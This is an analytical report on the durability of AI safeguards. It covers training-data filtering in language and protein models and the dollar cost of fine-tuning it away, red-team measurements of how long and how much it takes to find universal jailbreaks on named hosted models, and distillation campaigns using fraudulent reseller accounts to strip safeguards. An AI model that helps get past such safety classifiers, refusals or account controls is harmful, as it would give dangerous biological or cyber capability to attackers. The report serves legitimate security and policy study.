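A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models to answer them with and without the abstract. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when it had the abstract.

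This weakness matters most for the actors whom filtering was already least likely to stop, because they have documents to give the model. How much they would gain is less clear. The researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the test measures reading comprehension more than the ability to plan a project or notice a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues add that an actor who can find the right document for the model could read it himself. That argument weakens as models get better at combining many documents and doing their own research, and results from a 2025 model with 6.9 billion parameters are weak evidence about how much such models would help.

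Models with circuit-breaking tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer, a case where filtering did not help. The two safeguards therefore cover different weaknesses, and combining them gave the most resistance overall. But an actor with a copy of the weights can remove circuit-breaking by fine-tuning, after which the model can again use information from supplied documents. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

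Hosted models might benefit from this property. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter its model's training data and connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. An outsider would then find less in the model to extract, though someone who stole both the weights and the database would get everything.

The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods in addition to filtering. They had Claude rewrite the removed papers in two ways, one with errors a layman would not notice and one distorted almost to nonsense, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn real biology during fine-tuning, as measured by the multiple-choice test, but it often raised their scores on other measures. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit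 shortcuts, and that scattered errors don't produce a coherent false belief. They found no convincing evidence that the method improves on filtering alone.

Filtering also seems to work only on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined two small models from another team, one of which was trained on data without toxic and other harmful text. That model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, whereas rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. If so, filtering cannot replace training a model to refuse harmful requests.

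All of these results come from models that had rather limited knowledge even without filtering. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored about 50 percent on the original WMDP-Bio test. It scored 43 percent on the cleaned questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, scored about 65 percent. The models were also not chatbots, and could not search the web or carry out multi-step tasks. Maiwald and colleagues cite two later studies, on language models of up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters, in which filtering hurt larger models more. That is encouraging for developers, but these models are still far smaller than the ones people worry about.

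### A developer in the attacker's role

A research group with a modest budget can show that a safeguard fails, but its evidence that a safeguard holds is much less convincing, because a state or a large company could try harder to break it. The developer of an open-weight model is better placed to test whether a safeguard holds. It has the engineers, chips and training methods, and it can attack the model before release, while it can still decide to keep the weights private.

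O'Brien and colleagues mention that OpenAI's researchers reported extensive fine-tuning attacks in 2025 on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, but gave no figures for the number of examples or steps. Without these figures, an outsider can't estimate what the attacks cost or say whether a rival laboratory could have gone further. The result is also hard to compare with *Deep Ignorance*, whose main finding concerns the amount of fine-tuning.

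According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading companies had said by August 2025 that they filtered their training data for harmful content, but none explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. EleutherAI attributes this to commercial secrecy and fear of copyright lawsuits. Outsiders can infer very little from a company's statement that it filters about how much data or money an actor would need to reverse the filtering.

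### Protein and genome models

Biosecurity researchers also worry about open-weight models trained on biological sequences. Protein language models train on protein sequences, written as strings of letters, much as a chatbot trains on text. Genome language models do the same with DNA. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein, and the same ability could help somebody design a more dangerous pathogen. The models are usually much smaller than a leading chatbot, so they are easier to copy, run and modify.

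Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95 percent of frontier language models but only 1.4 percent of other biological AI models. Developers of large biological models who do take precautions usually filter the training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly worse at anything else.

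Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a study of Evo 2 by Princeton, the data company Scale and several other institutions. The study concluded that harmful knowledge may persist inside a filtered model. Its abstract, Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, reports that fine-tuning restored excluded knowledge quickly in some cases. The researchers also found useful signals in the model's internal representations before any fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that the excluded viruses share many biological patterns with the organisms and other viruses that stayed in the training data.

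Evo 2 has no version trained on unfiltered data, so when fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improves some of its abilities, nobody can tell how much of what filtering removed has been recovered. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, made this comparison possible for protein models by training both filtered and unfiltered versions. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

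The filters worked as intended, making models of every size worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins, while the change for other proteins was too small to matter. For mutations, the researchers compared each model's predicted ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. In the largest model, filtering out all viral proteins lowered the average correlation on 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124. Models of 150 million parameters or fewer showed no significant loss. Filtering reduced performance more in larger models because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99 percent as much on mutations in other proteins. Because there were so few viral measurements, the figure for viral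 mutations could be anywhere from 13 to 60 percent.

The loss in mutation prediction varied considerably between virus families. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, which the unfiltered models had handled best. Retroviruses were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that prediction had got worse at all. There was almost no change for the family that includes influenza. A filter can only remove an ability that the model would otherwise have had, and ESM-2 is relatively poor with viruses compared with other protein models. The same filter might therefore appear more effective on a better model.

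The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded proteins until the models matched their unfiltered versions. The table gives the cost of this in rented H100 time, at $4 per chip-hour. The dollar range for restoring sequence prediction in the largest model comes from Maiwald and colleagues, and the other figures are their computing estimates converted at the same rate.

| Model size (parameters) | Restoring prediction of viral sequences | Restoring prediction of viral mutations |
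|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | About $13 to $15 | About $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | About $16 to $23 |

The recovery was nearly complete. After the same additional training on laboratory measurements, the largest recovered model and its unfiltered counterpart scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins. The recovered models lost a little skill with non-viral proteins, but far less than they had regained on viral ones. UK AISI describes the safeguard as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning."

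Unlike the language models, the protein models also regained some of their lost capability from data that the filter had allowed. Training the largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations in one test, and 33 percent in another. The unfiltered model improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Even so, an actor with no viral data could recover part of the capability that filtering had removed.

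Maiwald and colleagues point out that the cost of restoring a model rises with its size and could become an obstacle for much larger models. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a model a hundred times larger than their biggest would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which is a lot for a student but trivial for a state institute. This is a long extrapolation from one training run at each size. The researchers also trained their models for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped.

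The protein study did not count the cost of finding the data. For a language model, somebody has to pick the useful papers out of a huge literature, and in *Deep Ignorance* O'Brien and colleagues expect this to take most of the money. Viral proteins are mostly in public databases already, labelled by the virus they come from. These labels let a developer filter precisely, but they also save an actor most of the expert work of reassembling the missing data. For an actor who doesn't already have the data, filtering is therefore a much lower barrier in protein models than in language models, although *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study measured different abilities and neither measured the ability to cause harm.

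The remaining barrier is the skill to fine-tune a model, and coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) may be lowering that barrier too. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that filtering slows or deters adversaries rather than blocking them when the data is public and the weights are open. It lists help with removing such safeguards as one way coding agents could add to the risk. AISI has also tested whether these agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, an actor might not need the original weights.

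Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models, or that governments and databases may have to control access to the data. One of their results supports controlling the data. When a filter removed only some viral families, the models performed worse mainly on those families, and what they had learned from the others did not make up for the loss. If a dangerous family's sequences were hard to obtain, an actor could not easily substitute data on its relatives. Restrictions would come too late for sequences already in public databases, but laboratories keep producing new data, including measurements of what particular mutations do. Restricting access to new data could keep it from most outsiders, though not from the institute that produced it.

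## Red-team tests: the time and money needed to break hosted models' safeguards

Red teams test how hard it is to get past a hosted model's refusal training and safety classifiers, and record how many hours or dollars they needed. These figures give only a rough estimate of what a real attacker would need, because a novice would take longer than the testers did and a state could assign more people to the job for much longer.

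Testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a broad range of forbidden requests, because a harmful project takes many questions and finding a new trick for each one would be slow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields harmful, accurate information. He distinguishes this from getting a model to say something toxic once.

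### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute summarised two years of testing in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute compared the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards and over 7 hours to break the later model's. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

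The two times measure different kinds of work. On the earlier model, the expert used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude any time someone else spent finding it. On the later model, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak before the provider fixed the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and two models are too few to establish a trend.

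At an assumed rate of $200 an hour for an expert, breaking the earlier model's safeguards would have cost about $33, and breaking the later model's about $1,400. Even the higher figure is well within the $10,000 that RAND allows for an OC2 operation, the work of one capable professional. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, so most actors would probably find it harder to find someone with the skill than to pay for the work.

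### Where developers put their effort

A model's safeguards can be much stronger on one subject than on another. Davies describes a model that took his team about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Safeguards also vary between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours.

AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which models and subjects it chooses to protect. Some subjects are also easier to guard because they have fewer harmless uses. Anthropic explains that security professionals break into systems and write exploits as part of their daily work, and that only the context separates this work from a crime. Strong protection against hacking therefore also blocks many honest users. For Fable 5, one of its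 2026 models, Anthropic expected to block such activities until it had better ways to limit them to known good users.

A more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked many models. AISI found that the models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may even be easier to attack if the classifier that monitors it is less capable than the model.

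AISI's tests in 2026 suggest that developers have since added serious safeguards against hacking requests, but that these can still be broken. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for them. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that these included tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

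Tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, had similar results. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its hacking ability. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

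### A price for each model

AISI rarely says which models its timings are for, which makes it hard to compare companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested four named models with the same attacks in July 2026 and expressed the results in dollars. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

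The team collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, too many to run, so the team drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The team tested each model on requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one domain.

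| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided trials | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

These results fit AISI's view that protection depends on the developer's effort. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent more than a year improving layered defences. Grok 4.5 was newer than Grok 4.3 and better protected in biology, but it had at least as many weaknesses in the other four domains. Grok 4.5 also answered 15 of 180 technical requests without a jailbreak when the team asked each one up to ten times.

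Biology was the exception on the two weaker models, where random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain. When the team sent requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked nearly all the biological ones before the model could answer, but almost none in the other domains. Google had evidently built a filter for biology and may not have built one for the rest.

The biology result is less certain than it looks, because other AI models graded the answers. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes. In biology they missed a third. The same graders confirmed ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, so they can't have missed a third of every attack's successes. But if they missed that many for a particular attack, it would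 have scored at most 67 percent, below the 75 percent bar, so some universal jailbreaks on the newer models may have gone uncounted. Undercounting is less of a worry for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the staff also checked 200 randomly chosen answers from slightly older Claude and GPT models and found no successful jailbreaks.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the findings were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. An Anthropic spokesperson credited sustained investment in safeguards.

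### How FAR.AI calculates the dollar figures

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent running the random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. These averages imply that the whole search cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

But a real attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, and many of the 63 may be small variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first one that works. In simplified form:

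cost ≈ price of one attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The price of an attempt is what the provider charges for the text sent and received. The number of combinations depends on how common working jailbreaks are, and near-copies count for less than distinct ideas in the formula. The number of attempts per combination reflects the roughly 100 requests needed to check that a jailbreak is reliable. A careful attacker saves money by dropping unpromising combinations after a few requests.

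By the careful-attacker method, one universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. If the attacker skips the quick trial and runs the full check on every combination, the median across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives $24 for a hacking jailbreak on Grok 4.5, presumably the simple average, while the careful-attacker method gives $206.

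The dollar amounts are therefore accurate only to within a factor of several, but the models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried. All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They exclude wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts, and FAR.AI warns that they are not market prices.

### Why "none found" is only a lower bound

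If 1,000 random trials produce no success, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would need about 330 trials on average to find one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues use this rule to calculate their $14,200 figure. Finding a universal jailbreak by this method would probably cost at least that much, if one exists among attacks of this kind.

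The $14,200 bound mostly reflects the size of the search. It is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, although these safeguards are very unlikely to be equally strong. Running ten times as many trials without a success would have raised the bound roughly tenfold, even if the safeguards were unchanged.

The bound also applies only to this search method, and a cleverer one might be much cheaper. For example, FAR.AI ran its attacks on GPT-5.5 too and found no universal jailbreak, but AISI's experts had developed one in six hours. Six hours would cost $1,200 at the assumed $200 an hour.

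AISI found a jailbreak in every system and FAR.AI found none in two of them, but these results are compatible because the tests differed. FAR.AI tested fixed combinations of mostly public methods, which Anthropic and OpenAI had been able to study. AISI's experts could invent new methods and change course when an attempt failed. OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's test, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol appear to stop an attacker who relies on known methods, but AISI's results before the launch of GPT-5.6 give little reason to think that its safeguards would stop a skilled team with a few days to work.

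### What expertise is worth

FAR.AI's two sets of trials give a rough measure of how much expertise helps an attacker. On Grok 4.5, a random combination had a 6.3 percent chance of being a universal jailbreak, while an expert's combination had a 77 percent chance, about 12 times as high. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, expertise raised the chance from 1.8 to 46 percent, or about 26-fold. An attacker trying random combinations would need about 16 trials for each success on Grok 4.5 and 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but one or two trials would usually be enough with the expert's combinations.

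The expert's skill would save little money. If every trial cost the same, it would cut the average cost of a jailbreak from $58 to about $5 on Grok 4.5 and from $278 to about $11 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations probably cost somewhat more to test, because more of them survive to the full check. The saving of $53 or $267 would pay for at most a little over an hour of the expert's time at the assumed rate. When a safeguard is this weak, an attacker with a few hundred dollars and the right software hardly needs an expert, though the expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several domains.

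The expert mostly made better use of weak points that the random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert-guided attacks tended to succeed more often where random attacks also did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert did not find different kinds of vulnerability.

The design of the test partly explains this result. The expert had to choose from the same 67 building blocks as the random search and spread the attacks evenly over the main types. One person made all 500 combinations and did not tailor them to any model. Experts who are free to develop new methods, as AISI's were, may be worth far more, especially against a model on which every known method fails. FAR.AI's trials can't be used to estimate the value of expertise against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because both success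 rates were zero.

### From a tester's hours to a state's months

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which repeatedly adjust to the model's responses, because these are often more complex and expensive. Well-resourced actors are best able to use them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) suggests that the exclusion matters. The study covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and a panel of three AI models checked each apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, but most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive, while simple disguises of a request had almost stopped working. Similarly, Gray Swan's later tests found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

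Attackers can also spend money on automation to replace some of the expert's time. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the expert hours needed to break a safeguard become a less useful measure of its strength, and the number of attempts an actor can make without losing its accounts matters more.

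No published test comes close to the effort a state could make. An operation rated OC4 on RAND's scale has 100 people for a year, or 160,000 hours if each works 1,600. That is more than 20,000 times the 7 hours AISI's expert needed. Since testers have repeatedly succeeded within hours, it would be surprising if such a team failed to find at least one universal jailbreak. Davies thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

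A state would then have to keep its access. UK AISI reports the weaknesses it finds so that the company can fix them, and says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens. A state would keep its jailbreak secret, so the provider would have to notice it in use. Suppose the provider found and blocked the state's jailbreak every week, and each replacement took 7 hours of work at $200 an hour. A year of access would then cost about $73,000 in labour. Even if each replacement took ten times as long, the $728,000 total would be within the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation, such as one by a criminal syndicate. Frequent fixes could still interrupt a project at a bad moment, and each detection could reveal which state was running it. Red-team tests can't measure the risk of exposure, because the testers have nothing to lose if the provider identifies them.

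An actor with one specific aim may not need a universal jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged narrow jailbreak for hacking led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch in June 2026. FAR.AI's July tests would not have counted such a jailbreak, because it would fail on most other requests in the same domain.

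Outsiders also have difficulty judging whether a claimed jailbreak gives an attacker anything useful. When a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its investigators can only find misuse they recognise.

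Neither AISI's timings nor FAR.AI's prices measure uplift. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. Some earlier jailbreaks made models noticeably less competent, though Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware, the scale gives each jailbreak four ratings from zero to three: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Added capability counts most, and is rated zero if an attacker could do as well with existing tools.

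That baseline suits the general public better than an intelligence service, which already has private tools and trained staff. The difference may be shrinking as models improve. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

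## Distillation campaigns and the evasion of regional bans

A company can use distillation to get around a hosted model's safeguards without asking it any forbidden questions. The company sends the hosted model, called the teacher, a large number of ordinary requests, such as programming problems, and trains its own model, called the student, on the answers.

The student model learns to imitate its training data. If the saved answers are mostly working programs and step-by-step solutions, the student gets better at programming and reasoning but gets few examples of the teacher refusing requests. The company can also delete any refusals before training. Safety classifiers and account checks stay on the provider's servers, so training on the answers doesn't copy them. The company that trains the student decides whether it has any safeguards.

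Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that students built this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if their developers publish the weights. In September 2026 Anthropic said its own research had also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because better reasoning helps with most tasks, and a student that already knows some biology from pretraining could presumably reason better about it. But a student can't learn facts that are in neither the teacher's answers nor its own training data, so distillation is probably better for copying skills than for recovering knowledge that a developer has withheld.

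### Lawful and unauthorised distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, has said that distillation improved the company's own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. The Chinese company DeepSeek explicitly permits others to distil R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, according to 林 (2026) in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. DeepSeek itself used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

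OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Breaking these terms isn't necessarily a crime. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes distillation as not illegal. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns. It says these typically rely on fraud, including false identities and stolen payment cards and API keys, which would be wrong whatever the user did with the output.

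Much distillation is unlicensed but done openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found researchers describing how they trained Chinese models on American ones. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and reuse it.

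Because anyone can read these papers, they are better evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers than a company's private logs are. But the papers can't confirm the far larger covert campaigns that Anthropic alleges.

### What Anthropic says it detected

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, when it said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

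| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
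| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |

Alibaba accounts for about 80 percent of the September total. According to Anthropic, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, and the answers helped to train three generations of Qwen models. After Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba replaced it with a second. Alibaba's staff also used Claude directly to build training software and work on new model designs.

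The campaigns adapted to Anthropic's products as well as to its bans. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. In February it said it had based the attributions on network addresses, the data attached to requests and signs in the campaigns' infrastructure. It said some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own services. But outsiders can't inspect the logs, so they have to take both the counts and the attributions on trust.

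Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and was preparing to go public when it published the September report. It also supports chip export controls, and uses the campaigns to argue that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show that these controls have failed. These interests are a reason for caution about its interpretation, though a company about to go public has little obvious reason to exaggerate how many millions of requests got past its defences.

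### Resellers and relayed requests

The accused companies mostly got around Anthropic's ban on use in China through proxy resellers, or "transfer stations", whose accounts appear to belong to customers in permitted countries. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

Resellers make it harder to tie an account to a company. Some of the accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, so a developer can obtain training data without contacting Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax became a reseller itself through a shell company that offered access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and did not disclose its owner.

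Moonshot allegedly also used resellers to relay its own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of these requests through 5,380 accounts and showed customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. 林 distinguishes this relaying from distillation. Claude produces each relayed answer at the time of the request, whereas a student model can answer on its own once trained. Moonshot allegedly did both, saving at least some of the relayed exchanges for training. Relaying could inflate Kimi's scores on tests of its online service, but it can't affect tests that outsiders run on the published weights.

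Relaying exposed customers' secrets to an American company. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek, which Anthropic also accuses of relaying, passed on working credentials for a Russian government database. For a company whose customers include state bodies, such leaks may be a more serious drawback of evasion than the price of the accounts.

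### What account bans cost a campaign

The effect of a ban depends on how much a replacement account costs and how much work each account does before it is lost. Suppose that Anthropic bans 10 percent of Alibaba's 3,500 accounts every day and that each replacement costs $50. Both numbers are invented. Alibaba would replace 350 accounts a day for $17,500. Spread over 3 million exchanges, that is about 0.6 cents each. In general:

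added cost per exchange = b × r / m

Here b is the share of accounts banned each day, r is the cost of replacing one, and m is the number of exchanges per account per day, about 857 at Alibaba's peak. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the pool, because a campaign twice as large loses twice as many accounts and collects twice as many answers.

If each answer costs 5 cents, another invented price, the bans raise the campaign's costs by about 12 percent. To double the costs by banning more accounts, Anthropic would have to remove 86 percent of the pool every day. It could also double them by raising the replacement cost from $50 to about $430, for instance with identity checks that are hard to fake, or by limiting each account to about 100 exchanges a day. But a limit that low would also stop many programmers who use Claude for legitimate work.

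Bans add more to the cost of each request when a campaign uses each account lightly. Moonshot's relayed requests averaged fewer than six per account per day, so the same ban rate and replacement cost would add about 90 cents to each request. The actual added cost was probably much smaller. Lightly used accounts look more like those of ordinary customers, which should lower the ban rate, and if a reseller's other customers used the same accounts, they would have shared the cost of replacing them.

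At these prices, three months of replacements would cost Alibaba about $1.6 million, and 151 million answers about $7.6 million. The total of roughly $9 million is close to the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation by a leading state-sponsored group. That is far more than most criminals could spend, but much less than the estimated $78 million for training GPT-4 in 2023. Stolen keys or flat-rate subscriptions would make the answers cheaper.

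### The White House memo and the joint advisory

The US government took up the companies' complaint in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports on a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that foreign actors were using distillation to release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He also said that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities and that distillation lets their makers deliberately remove security measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

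ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. He also said the administration was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would frighten Chinese laboratories. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose sanctions and add companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. But by mid-October the government had not listed any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

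In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say these companies took billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a weaker claim than direction or funding, and the agencies call it only likely. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

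The agencies recommend that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another and with cloud platforms.

Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out later. DeepSeek later published updated versions of both, which the agencies may have had in mind. But the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

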